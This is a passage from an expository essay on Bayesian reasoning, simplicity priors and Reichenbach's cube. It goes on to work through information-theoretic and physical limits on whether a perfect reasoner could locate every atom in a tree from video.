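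Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction leads to the same place from a different starting point. In the 1960s he proposed a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can state, with a weight that halves for each extra bit in the shortest program stating it. This is the standard simplicity prior. Suppose the data are a sequence of bits produced by some computable rule, possibly with randomness, whose shortest program is K bits long. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors of the predictor's probabilities for each next bit, measured against the true probabilities and added up over all time, come to at most

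K × (ln 2)/2.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, the expected squared errors sum to at most 347, so at most about 35,000 of them can exceed 0.01, even in an endless sequence. This is because the predictor gives the true rule a prior weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the rule's length in bits. It therefore gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true rule gives it. Prediction errors lower the predictor's probability relative to the true rule's on average, so limiting the total fall also limits the total error.

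This guarantee covers every computable world with a single prior. But if one program simulates a light block and another a heavy one, and both give the same probabilities to every bit, the predictor can put all its weight on the wrong program and still satisfy the bound.

### Ranking hypotheses that fit equally well

A simplicity prior can still strongly favour one of two equivalent hypotheses. Suppose one program simulates the block on the spring and another simulates the same block plus an invisible spectator who has no effect on anything. If the shortest versions are 1,000 and 1,020 bits long, the prior favours the world without the spectator by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Because both programs predict the same film, watching it doesn't change these odds.

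The prior helps less with the mass of the block. "Mass 1, stiffness 10" and "mass 2, stiffness 20" take about the same number of bits to write down, so neither has much of an advantage, and any advantage may depend on the units. A block of exactly one pound has a mass of 0.45359237 kilograms. Those eight digits take about 27 bits to spell out, while a program that works in pounds can just write "1".

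The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the choice of units is a small example of this. Any language that can express all computations can run programs written in any other by adding a translator of fixed length, so switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant. But that constant can easily exceed 20 bits. We can even design a language to favour the spectator, in which "0" stands for the entire spectator program and every other program is its old version with a "1" in front. The spectator world then takes 1 bit and the plain world 1,001, so the odds are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the spectator.

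When hypotheses make different predictions, the choice of description language matters less as data come in. If each observation favours the true hypothesis by one bit on average, about a thousand observations make up for a thousand-bit handicap. When hypotheses are equivalent, no observation reduces the handicap, so the choice of language has a permanent effect. Calling the spectator language contrived means that it takes a long time to describe in some more ordinary language, so a defender of simplicity who fairly objects that nobody would choose it must also defend the choice of that ordinary language.

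Philosophers have long argued about rival theories that fit all the evidence. In *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), the philosopher W. V. Quine considered the thesis that any complete theory of the world has rivals that agree with it about every possible observation but cannot be reconciled with it by rewording. He wavered between calling both theories in such a pair true and calling only whichever one he was using true.

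Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected, in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), that equivalence may not last, because new instruments and new background theories change what counts as an observable consequence. In the spring example, the added weight ended the equivalence. They also argued that evidence can favour one of two equivalent theories indirectly, by supporting a broader theory that it belongs to. In Bayesian terms, this indirect support has to enter through the prior, which may come from earlier evidence about other things. For example, someone who has handled a hundred springs from the same factory has good reason to expect a particular stiffness before seeing the film.

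No such experience bears on the invisible spectator, and the dispute there is about simplicity itself. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats simplicity as a practical reason to use a theory, not a reason to believe it. Realists reply that everyone needs some prior, and that anyone who refuses to prefer the simpler hypothesis will have to take invisible spectators seriously. This reply has some force, since few people could accept such a prior, but it doesn't show that simple worlds are more often real. Solomonoff's bound justifies the simplicity prior as a tool for prediction, and the spectator's existence makes no difference to prediction. A preference for simplicity will matter again when several laws of gravity fit the same few frames of film, though those laws, unlike hypotheses about the spectator, can predict different later frames.

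### Birds outside the cube

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, thought that probability could justify belief in things nobody can observe. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938) he imagined a world where everyone lives inside an enormous cube with walls of translucent white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. Mirrors cast a second set of shadows on one of the walls. The inhabitants can't get near the walls, so they see only the birds' shadows.

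At first the inhabitants take the shadows for dark spots that move at random. Then one of them, whom Reichenbach calls Copernicus, looks through a telescope and notices that the spots come in pairs. If a shadow on the ceiling has a short neck, so does its partner on the wall, and the two wag their tails at the same moment. Copernicus concludes that each pair has a single cause, an animal outside the cube.

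Neuber's *Reichenbach* (2021) gives the argument in a form due to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who compares how probable the observations are on two hypotheses. Either the two shadows in each pair have a common cause, or they are independent and match by coincidence. Suppose each shadow wags its tail during one second in ten. If the shadows are independent, both wag in 1% of seconds and both stay still in 81%, so they match 82% of the time. If they have a common cause, suppose they match 99% of the time, to allow for mistakes at the telescope. Then a run of 100 matching seconds has a probability of about 0.37 if there is a common cause and about 2.4 in a billion if there is not. The run favours a common cause by about 150 million to one, so even an inhabitant who at first thought a common cause a thousand times less likely than coincidence should now be convinced of it.

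Reichenbach later generalized this reasoning into the principle that an improbable coincidence must have a common cause. Sober rejects the principle but keeps the comparison of likelihoods. His *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* is named for two quantities that are correlated because both rose over a long period, although neither affects the other and they need not share a cause. Similarly, two unconnected shadows in the cube would be correlated if both lengthened through the afternoon, so their correlation would be poor evidence for a bird. Matching tail-wags that follow no trend are much better evidence.

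The comparison works only because coincidence predicts the shadows badly. Reichenbach saw that an opponent could propose a better rival, that nothing exists outside the cube and a law of nature makes each ceiling shadow act directly on its partner on the wall. This hypothesis predicts the same matching tail-wags as the bird hypothesis, so the ratio of likelihoods is now 1. The inhabitants are in the same position as someone trying to infer the block's mass from the film. If they began with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of birds over a direct link, watching the shadows will never change those odds.

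Reichenbach's answer was that the inhabitants should consider the birds more probable from the start. Whenever they have seen two matching shadows on screens inside the cube, they have also found a third object casting both, so a third object is probably there this time too. He recognised that this was an argument about priors, which he called initial probabilities. According to Neuber, Sober is sceptical of the argument for that reason, while Wesley Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach's, thought that the common-cause principle solved the problem of finding priors for theories about unobservable things.

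The argument seems reasonable for people in a cube, who can learn from ordinary shadows. It isn't conclusive, because light from a spot on one thin screen can produce a matching spot on another screen behind it, and an inhabitant who had seen that would have some evidence for direct links. But Reichenbach also wanted to show that sense impressions have causes outside the mind, and there are no past cases to learn from here, because any attempt to look at an impression's external cause produces another impression. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made a related objection in a review of the book that Neuber quotes. Reichenbach held that a probability is a frequency in a series of cases, but Nagel replied that universes "are not so plentiful as blackberries." *On Reichenbach’s argument for scientific realism* likewise separates the argument for unobservable entities from its extension to the whole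 external world, and criticises both.

Sober tried to strengthen this step by appealing to intervention. He imagines sitting on a beach, where the sight of breaking waves is correlated with the sound of crashing. If he shuts his eyes, the sound continues, and if he blocks his ears, he still sees the waves, so neither experience seems to cause the other. In the cube, an inhabitant could shine a bright lamp at the ceiling to wash out the shadow there. If the shadow on the wall keeps wagging its tail, that counts against the claim that the ceiling shadow causes its movement.

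An opponent can revise the claim, perhaps by saying that the link runs between invisible states of the cloth, which the lamp doesn't disturb, or that on the beach one early experience caused all the later ones. Each revision makes the hypothesis fit the data again but also makes it more complex, so it gets a lower probability under a simplicity prior. The inhabitants who reject the revised versions are relying on the prior again, but the experiments have already eliminated the simpler rivals.

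### Is there anything left to disagree about?

On a realist reading, the birds either exist or they don't, and the inhabitants should give odds of 19 to 1 that they do. The positivists in Reichenbach's story deny that there are two hypotheses. They say that if no observation possible inside the cube could distinguish statements about birds from statements about linked shadows, the two mean the same thing, and Copernicus has only found a vivid way of describing pairs of spots. A positivist Bayesian would add the two probabilities together and see no question about how to divide the total.

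Reichenbach replied with a different test of meaning, by which two statements mean the same thing if and only if every possible observation gives them the same probability. The bird and linked-shadow hypotheses have different probabilities given the same observations, so they differ in meaning, even though no observation will ever favor one over the other. But this reply depends on the two having different priors. Someone who gave them equal priors would have to conclude that they meant the same thing, which is odd because only one of them implies that there are animals outside. Neuber concludes that Reichenbach's position was unstable and moved between realism and a kind of pragmatism.

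Van Fraassen's empiricism avoids that difficulty. He accepts that "there are birds" makes a real claim about the unseen side of the cloth, but holds that doing science requires believing only that the shadows behave as if there were birds. That belief is always at least as probable as belief in the birds, because it is true whenever the theory of birds is true and in other cases too. The inhabitants can predict the shadows just as well if they believe only this. But they are left without an opinion on whether the birds exist, and they may need one if anything they care about happens outside the cube.

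In the nineteenth century nobody could detect an individual atom, just as nobody inside the cube could see the birds directly. Neuber notes that Reichenbach cited the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who had defended the independent existence of atoms even then. Cloud chambers later showed the tracks of single charged particles, which Reichenbach compared to making a hole in the wall of the cube. He didn't think even a hole would give certainty, since the birds seen through it might be an optical illusion. But the tracks made atoms so probable that, in his view, no practical doubt remained. They could do this because the atomic theory and its rivals no longer predicted the same observations.

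## Could a perfect reasoner locate every atom in a tree from a video?

*The Pointers Problem* claims that a perfect Bayesian could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video feed, but it gives no supporting calculation. We can supply one by comparing the number of bits needed to specify the tree's microstate with the number of bits a camera delivers.

Suppose the oak has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and, for now, that it is all water. That much water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁸ molecules. At room temperature, its entropy is about 70 joules per kelvin per mole, which chemists find by measuring how much heat water absorbs as it warms from near absolute zero. This thermal entropy measures how many microstates are compatible with the water's temperature and pressure, so it is the same entropy as before, expressed in different units. Dividing by 5.76 (the gas constant times ln 2)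 converts it to about 12 bits per molecule, as if each molecule had more than 4,000 equally likely states. Specifying the microstate of the whole tree therefore takes about 4 × 10²⁹ bits.

A raw high-definition video has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each taking 24 bits, so a frame is about 50 million bits. At 60 frames a second, the camera delivers 3 × 10⁹ bits a second, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ a day. A day of video therefore has one bit for every 1.3 × 10¹⁴ molecules in the tree, about as many as in a water droplet a fiftieth of a millimetre across. The camera would have to run for about 300 times the age of the universe to deliver 4 × 10²⁹ bits, and the atoms would move during that time.

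### From a bit count to a limit

A shortage of bits limits even a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Let X be the tree's microstate and V the video. As with the look at the oak's foliage, the mutual information between them cannot exceed the entropy of the observation, and a file of n bits has an entropy of at most n. So the average entropy that remains satisfies

H(X | V) = H(X) − I(X; V) ≥ H(X) − H(V) ≥ H(X) − n.

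After a day of video of the oak, at least 4 × 10²⁹ − 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of uncertainty remain. The video can remove at most the second number, which is less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the first.

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns remaining entropy into a chance of error. If X has M possible values, anyone who guesses X from V will be wrong with probability at least

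(H(X | V) − 1) / log₂ M.

For example, if ten fair coins lie under ten cups and a helper who has seen them can send only a three-bit message, at least seven bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, a guess at all ten coins is then wrong at least (7 − 1)/10, or 60%, of the time. If the tree's microstates are treated as equally likely, the same formula gives at most about a 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of identifying the correct one.

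Both figures far overstate the chance of success. A three-bit message can take only eight forms, so the guesser can name at most eight of the 1,024 arrangements of the coins, and the chance of being right is at most 1 in 128. In general, when there are 2ᴴ equally likely arrangements and the message has n bits, the chance of success is at most 2ⁿ⁻ᴴ. For the tree, that is a decimal point followed by about 10²⁹ zeros. Fano's inequality gives a weaker limit because it uses only the average amount of information, so it also covers signals that usually reveal nothing and very occasionally reveal everything, which a file of fixed length can't do.

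The entropy bound is an average, so a particular video might in principle leave much less uncertainty than the rest. The direct count also limits the probability of getting a video that leaves only one possible arrangement. Each such video can be no more probable than the arrangement it leaves, and there are at most 2ⁿ videos, so their total probability is at most 2ⁿ⁻ᴴ.

### How rough is the count?

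The count contains several approximations, and together they would have to be wrong by a factor of about 10¹⁵ to rescue the watcher.

Thermal entropy covers how the molecules move and turn as well as where they are, while Wentworth's claim is only about positions. But even if just one of the 12 bits per molecule concerned position, the total would still be 3 × 10²⁸ bits, more than 100 trillion times what the camera delivers in a day.

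Wood is also more orderly than water. Cellulose is made of glucose units, and crystalline glucose has about 0.3 times as much entropy per gram as water. If the solid half of a fresh tree is similar, the total falls by about a third. Someone who knows the structure of cellulose and the position of one small crystal can also place the atoms in that crystal fairly accurately without more data. But roughly half of a living tree is water, which has no such pattern, so the watcher still can't locate the atoms in the sap.

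The count makes the watcher's task easier in two ways. Thermal entropy treats arrangements that differ only by swapping identical molecules as the same, so the watcher only has to say where there is a water molecule, not which one it is. It also counts quantum states, so the watcher never has to give positions more precisely than quantum mechanics allows.

A video contains less information about the tree than its raw file size suggests. An oak on a still day looks much the same from one frame to the next, and most of the change in individual pixels is noise.

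### What the lens lets through

A longer file would not help if the light reaching the camera carried no trace of individual atoms. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, so a lens turns every point in the scene into a small blurred disc. Two points blur together when the angle between them is less than about 1.22 λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the opening. For green light (λ = 550 nanometres) and a webcam with an opening of 2.2 millimetres, this angle is about 0.0003 radians, or 1.5 millimetres at a distance of 5 metres. Atoms in a solid are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so a patch of bark 1.5 millimetres square has about 4 × 10¹³ atoms on its surface alone, and the light from all of them blurs into about one pixel.

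This diffraction limit determines when two points merge into one blur, but a reasoner who knows the shape of the blur can find the centre of a single isolated point much more precisely. With N photons, the error shrinks to roughly the width of the blur divided by √N. Reducing 1.5 millimetres to a tenth of a nanometre takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ photons, all from the same atom. Even an atom driven as hard as possible by a laser emits only about 10⁸ photons a second, and about one of those enters the webcam. Collecting enough photons would take about six million years, and the atom would have to stay still and have no glowing neighbours. An atom in bark has trillions of neighbours within the same blur.

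The patch's total brightness is no more useful, because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons per frame on average, the count typically varies by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), even when nothing in the scene changes. Removing one surface atom might change the light from the patch by one part in 4 × 10¹³. The pixel would need about 10²⁷ photons to distinguish that change from random variation. Moving the atom slightly would usually be even harder to detect than removing it.

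### A hundred million copies of one fact

Scattered light does record some positions very well. Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated that sunlight shining on a grain of dust one micrometre across imprints the grain's location in the scattered photons about 100 million times within a millionth of a second. Quantum Darwinism is the theory that people agree about where things are because an object's surroundings carry many copies of the same information about it.

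Their calculation starts with a small sphere in a superposition of two places a distance Δx apart. Each photon that scatters off the sphere leaves in a slightly different state depending on the place. Riedel and Zurek divided the photons into batches and asked how large a batch must be to contain nearly all the information about which place the sphere is in. The number of such batches is the redundancy. The information is only one bit, and every batch after the first only confirms it. The 100 million copies therefore explain why different observers can agree about the grain, but they don't add new facts about it.

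While the sphere and Δx are both much smaller than the wavelength, the rate at which copies form grows with the sixth power of the sphere's radius and the square of Δx, so halving the radius makes copies form 64 times more slowly. For a carbon atom, which has an effective radius of about 0.12 nanometres, Riedel and Zurek's formula gives a time on the order of ten million years for even one copy to form in full sunlight with a Δx of a tenth of a nanometre. The formula also assumes an object heavy enough to stay where it is, whereas an atom in wood vibrates some ten trillion times a second.

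Conditions inside the trunk are worse. Little sunlight gets past the bark, and the remaining radiation is the wood's own faint infrared glow, which comes almost equally from every side. Riedel and Zurek (2011), in *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, found that perfectly uniform illumination produces no copies of the information about an object's position. A photon leaving in some direction could have come from the left and scattered off an object in one place, or from the right and scattered off the object in another, and nothing about the photon distinguishes these cases. This is why, in their example, an observer in an oven who relies on scattered radiation can see nothing. No trunk has a perfectly even temperature, and slightly uneven lighting would slow the copying rather than prevent it. But wood reabsorbs its own infrared glow within a fraction of a millimetre, so those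 photons don't reach the camera.

An atom's neighbours do carry a record of its position, since they keep bumping into it. Riedel and Zurek point out that when the parts of an environment interact strongly with each other, as air molecules do, they scramble such records until no accessible part of the environment contains them. The atoms in wood interact even more strongly.

Even for dust, physicists dispute what the 100 million copies mean. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, objects that the calculation assumes a grain much smaller than the wavelength of the light. (A grain a micrometre across is wider than any visible wavelength, so the figure is at best rough.) Where the calculation does apply, the record consists of tiny shifts in the photons' phase, which he calls virtually undetectable. Neither eyes nor ordinary cameras measure phase. For things about as wide as a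 hair or wider, ordinary optics applies, and brightness and colour show where they are. A webcam can therefore follow a falling leaf, but the light that reaches it contains almost no information about the leaf's individual atoms.

### A short program for the world

The argument so far assumes that the atoms could be almost anywhere the tree's temperature and structure allow. But a perfect reasoner might be able to locate them if the world is deterministic and had a simple beginning. A short computer program could then generate the world's whole history, including the position of every atom in the oak. With unlimited computation and a simplicity prior, the reasoner could test all the short programs against the video, discard those that fail to reproduce it, and run the one that remains to find the atoms' positions.

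A pseudorandom number generator shows how this would work on a small scale. Suppose a known generator turns a 20-bit seed into a million bits that look like coin tosses. Someone who sees the first 100 bits can try all of the roughly one million seeds, and almost certainly only one will fit. They can then use that seed to compute the other 999,900 bits. If the bits had come from real coin tosses, the first 100 would not help predict the rest.

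The entropy bound still holds in such a world, but it starts from a much smaller prior entropy. The figure of 4 × 10²⁹ bits came from a prior that treats every microstate compatible with the tree's large-scale properties as equally likely. A simplicity prior puts most of its weight on the few microstates that short programs produce. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) roughly estimates that a program for the known laws of particle physics and gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and perhaps only a tenth of that in its shortest form. Twenty thousand bytes is 160,000 bits, about 0.3% of one frame of video. If that program also fixed every event, the watcher would have far more data than they needed.

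The argument holds even for chaotic systems. In these systems, a microscopic difference at the start soon becomes a large one, which is why nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead. But the physicist Tegmark (1996) points out in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that the shortest program for the final state can compute the initial state and run the laws of physics forward. So describing the final state takes hardly more information than describing the initial one, however complicated the final state looks. The program might take extremely long to run, but an ideal Bayesian has unlimited computing time.

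Quantum mechanics seems to be an obstacle, because its laws give only probabilities for what happens next. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber answers that the apparent noise in a discrete universe could come from a pseudorandom generator, so the universe's history would still have a finite description. He argues that quantum physics does not rule out that our universe is like this, and he assumes that it is because he thinks simple explanations are preferable.

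### The bits that pick out one tree

If quantum events are truly random, the short program does not exist. Schrödinger's equation, which governs how a quantum system changes over time, is a short formula, but it does not determine which of several possible outcomes happens in a random event. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, describes the outcome as additional information that the laws don't contain. A program for the history of such a world has to include a record of the outcomes. Molecular collisions amplify tiny differences very quickly, so the outcomes soon affect where every molecule in the sap is. Without the record, running the laws forward gives the watcher only a probability distribution over microstates, and the counting argument applies again to those microstates.

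Some physicists accept the many-worlds interpretation, in which nothing happens at random because every possible outcome occurs in its own branch of the world. Tegmark uses this to argue that the universe as a whole may contain almost no information. He suggests that its quantum state was simple and nearly uniform shortly after the Big Bang. The uncertainty principle forbids a perfectly uniform state, so the early universe was a superposition of slightly different arrangements of matter, and gravity then magnified the differences. Today's quantum state would contain a branch where the Earth formed here and another where it formed a metre further north. Describing all the branches together takes as little information as it did at the start, but specifying any one branch takes an enormous amount.

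In Tegmark's example, an experimenter named Angélica measures the spins of a series of silver atoms and writes 1 for up and 0 for down. After four atoms there are sixteen branches, and she has a different list in each. The phrase "every list of four digits" completely describes all the branches together, and the description for a million atoms is barely longer. But the Angélica who wrote 1001 needs four bits to specify her list, and after a million atoms she would need a million bits.

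The watcher in front of the oak is in a similar position. If they discover the short program for the whole quantum state and run it, the output contains every branch, including a vast number where the same camera records the same video. If quantum fluctuations constantly affect the motion of the sap, as Tegmark's argument suggests, these branches should contain about as many different arrangements of the tree's atoms as its thermal entropy allows. The watcher has to identify their own branch to locate the atoms in their tree. A video of n bits can supply at most n bits of that information, so the shortage is as large as before.

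Hutter argues that a theory of the whole universe is useless for prediction until it also specifies the observer. He says a complete theory must include the initial conditions, the laws, the observer's location, any random noise, and what the observer can perceive. He uses a video camera as the observer to avoid modelling a human. He judges a theory by the combined length of two programs, one that produces the world and one that extracts the observer's data from it.

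The second program matters because it is easy to write a very short program whose output contains everything. Write out the counting numbers in binary, one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 …

Any finite string of bits appears somewhere in this sequence, including a complete digital record of the oak. But to find the record, we would need to know where to look, and the most obvious address is the record itself, read as a binary number. Although the program that generates the sequence is tiny, that address is as long as the record. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about programs that run every computable universe, which are much shorter than a program for one typical universe among them.

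An address within a single universe, by contrast, is very short. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, fewer than it takes to store five pixels. Picking out one camera, one tree and one moment would add little. So in a deterministic universe with a simple start and no branches, the counting argument fails even when the observer's address is included. The address becomes long only when it has to include the results of random events or the choice of a branch.

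### If the noise had a seed

The counting argument therefore holds if quantum events are random or if the world branches. It also holds in a deterministic world with a complicated start, because the program then has to include the starting arrangement. David Bohm's pilot-wave theory, for example, gives particles definite paths and leaves nothing to chance after the beginning, but it treats their starting positions as random, so the missing information is in those positions. The argument fails in a world like Schmidhuber's, where the laws, the starting state and the generator of the noise all have short descriptions.

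Nobody knows whether our world is like that. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) calls the existence of a short program for the universe an open question. It agrees with Konrad Zuse, Stephen Wolfram and Edward Fredkin that there is one, and lists Seth Lloyd and David Deutsch among those who disagree. Tegmark makes the more modest claim that the whole is simple even though each branch is not, but *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* argues that several physical processes, notably black hole evaporation, count against it. If that argument is right, there is no short program even for the whole, so the objection fails however complex the branches are.

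Unlike the invisible spectator discussed earlier, Schmidhuber's hypothesis affects what people observe. He predicts that apparently random events, such as radioactive decays, follow undiscovered patterns. An ideal Bayesian could test this, because true randomness gives each new bit of noise a probability of one half, while the right generator predicts it with certainty. A generator that takes 1,000 bits to state starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ against true randomness, reaches even odds after 1,000 bits of noise, and is favored by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 after 1,100. If the noise is truly random, the chance that any generator of that length will match all 1,100 bits is negligible.

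The random arrival of photons, which hides the atoms from an ordinary observer, is a quantum process that affects almost every pixel. In Schmidhuber's world, a single frame would contain far more than 1,100 bits of this noise. Although the noise makes the picture worse, it would be the watcher's best available evidence about the oak's atoms.

No real observer could use it this way. Schmidhuber notes that no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so physicists cannot expect to find the most compact description of the universe even if it has one. Even an ideal Bayesian would not be quite certain. A rival program could reproduce the video and then move one molecule deep in the trunk. Specifying the molecule takes about 95 bits, and describing the move might take another 50, so each rival has about 2⁻¹⁴⁵ times the weight of the original program. There are about 2⁹⁵ molecules,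 so the rivals together have about 2⁻⁵⁰ times its weight. The ideal Bayesian would therefore know where everything in the tree was, with about a one in 10¹⁵ chance that a single molecule was out of place.

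## Would longer watching or better instruments close the gap?

A single frame of a falling leaf shows where the leaf is but not how fast it is moving. With two frames taken a sixtieth of a second apart, the watcher can work out its speed by dividing the distance between the two positions by the time. A longer record can therefore reveal things that no single frame contains, and perhaps a long enough film of the oak would reveal its atoms.

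Engineers who design control systems, such as autopilots, have studied when this works. *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System* (2016) describes their concept of observability, which gives the conditions under which a history of measurements is enough to estimate a system's full state. The leaf's position and velocity meet those conditions, but a train's position doesn't if a passenger can see only the speedometer. The readings would be the same wherever the train had started, so the passenger can't work out how far they are from home, however long they watch.

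Even when a history determines the hidden state, working backward to that state can magnify measurement errors. If each measured position of the leaf is off by about a millimetre, the velocity calculated from two neighbouring frames is off by about 85 millimetres a second.

### Enough readings, if they are perfect

The most hopeful result for the watcher is a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published in 1981. Suppose that d numbers describe a system's state, that the state changes by a fixed, smooth, deterministic rule T, and that the possible states form a compact space, so that none of the numbers can run off to infinity. An observer reads a single quantity h at regular intervals. As *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) states the result, for generic choices of T and h the list of 2d + 1 successive readings

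h(x), h(Tx), h(T²x), …, h(T²ᵈx)

is different for every starting state x. For a frictionless pendulum, whose state is an angle and a velocity, five readings of one quantity are enough.

A rough count explains the 2d + 1. A pair of different states has 2d numbers that we could adjust to make their readings match, and each reading that has to match uses up one of them. With 2d readings, some pairs may still match, but one more reading usually leaves none. *On the Shroer-Sauer-Ott-Yorke predictability conjecture for time-delay embeddings* (2021) proves that about half as many readings are enough if the observer accepts failures that have probability zero.

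The word "generic" allows for exceptions. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) notes that a given observable may not distinguish some states. For example, a camera that records only the height of a pendulum's bob gives the same readings for a swing to the left and its mirror image on the right, however many readings it takes. Tilting the camera slightly makes the two swings distinguishable.

The oak has about 10²⁹ atoms, and each is described by six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. That makes d about 6 × 10²⁹, so the theorem requires more than 10³⁰ readings. A high-definition frame contains about six million colour values. Even if each value counts as a separate reading, the camera would need about 7,000 times the age of the universe to collect enough.

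A more serious obstacle is that the theorem assumes perfect readings. A perfect reading is a number with infinitely many digits, which could hold more information than every video ever made, whereas a colour value in an ordinary video has eight bits. This is why Takens' theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier count of the bits in the tree and the film. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) notes that analysts never have infinitely long, noise-free observations, and warns that using too many successive readings amplifies the noise exponentially. This happens because, as *Selecting embedding delays* (2023) explains, two states can look close together in the reconstruction when they are not close in reality. A small error in the readings then leaves a large uncertainty about the true state.

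The reconstruction is also only a smoothly distorted copy of the real state space, and *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026) notes that the distortion is not known in advance. An observer who knew no physics would have a separate point for each state of the oak but would not know which direction in the reconstruction corresponded to a particular carbon atom moving left. An ideal Bayesian who knew the laws of physics and the optics could undo the distortion.

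Scientists use Takens' theorem successfully, but for systems with far fewer relevant variables. *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System* mentions the possibility of reconstructing a turbulent fluid's whole attractor, the set of states it settles into, from measurements at one point. Those states describe the fluid's swirls and currents, not its individual molecules.

### Chaos helps, then outruns the camera

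Chaos makes prediction hard, but it can help an observer, because details too small to see grow exponentially and eventually become visible.

A process starts with a number between 0 and 1, and at every step doubles it and drops any whole part. An observer sees only whether the current number is below one half, and writes 0 if it is and 1 if not. Starting from 0.3, the sequence is 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, and the observer writes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. These are the first binary digits of 0.3. After ten of these crude readings the observer knows the starting number to within about a thousandth, and after twenty to within about a millionth.

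But although a longer record shows more precisely where the system was, the observer still knows only which half of the range the current number is in. Molecular motion, unlike this system, can run backward as well as forward, so past readings can reveal part of the atoms' present state. The observer has to wait for later readings to learn the rest.

Now suppose the number is multiplied by four at each step instead of two. Each step shifts the binary digits two places, but the observer still writes down only one digit, so even an endless record would omit every second digit of the starting number.

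The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, or entropy rate, measures how fast a system generates new detail. It is one bit per step for doubling and two bits for multiplying by four. *Complementability and maximality in different contexts* (2018) gives two relevant theorems. By the Kolmogorov–Sinai theorem, if a coarse record, continued forever in both directions, determines the exact state, then the record's entropy rate must equal the system's. A record's entropy rate can't exceed the number of bits it stores per step, so such a record must store at least as many bits per step as the system generates. By Wolfgang Krieger's generator theorem, if a reversible system has a finite entropy rate of h bits per step and doesn't split into separate parts, then some record with at most 2ʰ + 1 different readings per step determines the exact state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular instrument, such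 as a camera pointed at the bark, will produce that record.

To compare a camera with real molecules, we need their entropy rate. Van Beijeren, Dorfman and colleagues, in *The Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy for Dilute Gases in Equilibrium*, derived a formula for a thin gas of hard spheres. The rate per molecule is

ν × [−ln(πnσ³) + 0.562],

where ν is the number of collisions each molecule has per second, n is the number of molecules per unit volume, and σ is a molecule's diameter. In their simulations the logarithmic term fitted very well and the constant 0.562 less well, but for air the constant contributes less than a tenth of the total. With about seven billion collisions a second, the formula gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ bits a second for each molecule of air.

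One molecule of air therefore generates about a billion bits in the sixtieth of a second between frames. A frame holds about 50 million bits, so even a camera used only to record that molecule could capture only about a twentieth of what it generates.

The rate is so high because a molecule in air travels roughly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in its direction by about 200. *Hamiltonian dynamics, nanosystems, and nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* estimates that an observer loses one decimal digit of precision about every 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Someone who knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a room to twenty digits could follow them for about two nanoseconds. For the chaotic tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion, the same precision would be enough to follow the motion for more than five years.

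The formula doesn't apply to sap, which is a liquid, and we can't just scale the figure up with density. According to *What does dynamical systems theory teach us about fluids?* (2015), the entropy rate in one simulated two-dimensional fluid rises with density to a peak, then becomes very small near the freezing point. But even if each of the oak's 3 × 10²⁸ or so molecules generated detail a million times more slowly than a molecule of air, the total would still be about 2 × 10³³ bits a second, compared with the camera's 3 × 10⁹. Longer watching would then add to the shortfall, because the tree would generate far more detail each second than the camera records.

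Chaos does amplify molecular events to visible size. In a simplified model of turbulence, *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) found that the random motion of molecules affects the largest swirls within a few turnover times (one turnover time is how long a swirl takes to go round). So how a gust shakes the crown may depend on what individual air molecules were doing shortly before. But seeing whether a leaf ends up on the left or the right gives the watcher only about one bit of information about all those molecules together.

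A real oak isn't a closed system either. It draws water from the soil and loses it through its leaves, so many of the molecules in the crown at noon have gone by evening. In full sun, more than 10²² photons strike the crown every second. To apply Takens' theorem, we would have to count the soil, the air and the sunlight as part of the system, which would make d much larger. We could instead treat these influences as random. Then, as *Brownian motion and diffusion* explains, the entropy rate is finite at a fixed resolution but grows without limit as the resolution improves, so no finite record could capture the exact path.

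### Twenty-three thousand atoms in a speck of metal

If the camera is the problem, a different instrument may solve it. An electron accelerated through 200,000 volts has a wavelength of about 2.5 picometres (trillionths of a metre), some 200,000 times shorter than green light. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman challenged electron microscopists to locate individual atoms. *Three-dimensional coordinates of individual atoms in materials revealed by electron tomography* (2015) cites this challenge and reports the positions of 3,769 atoms near the tip of a tungsten needle, with a precision of about 19 picometres.

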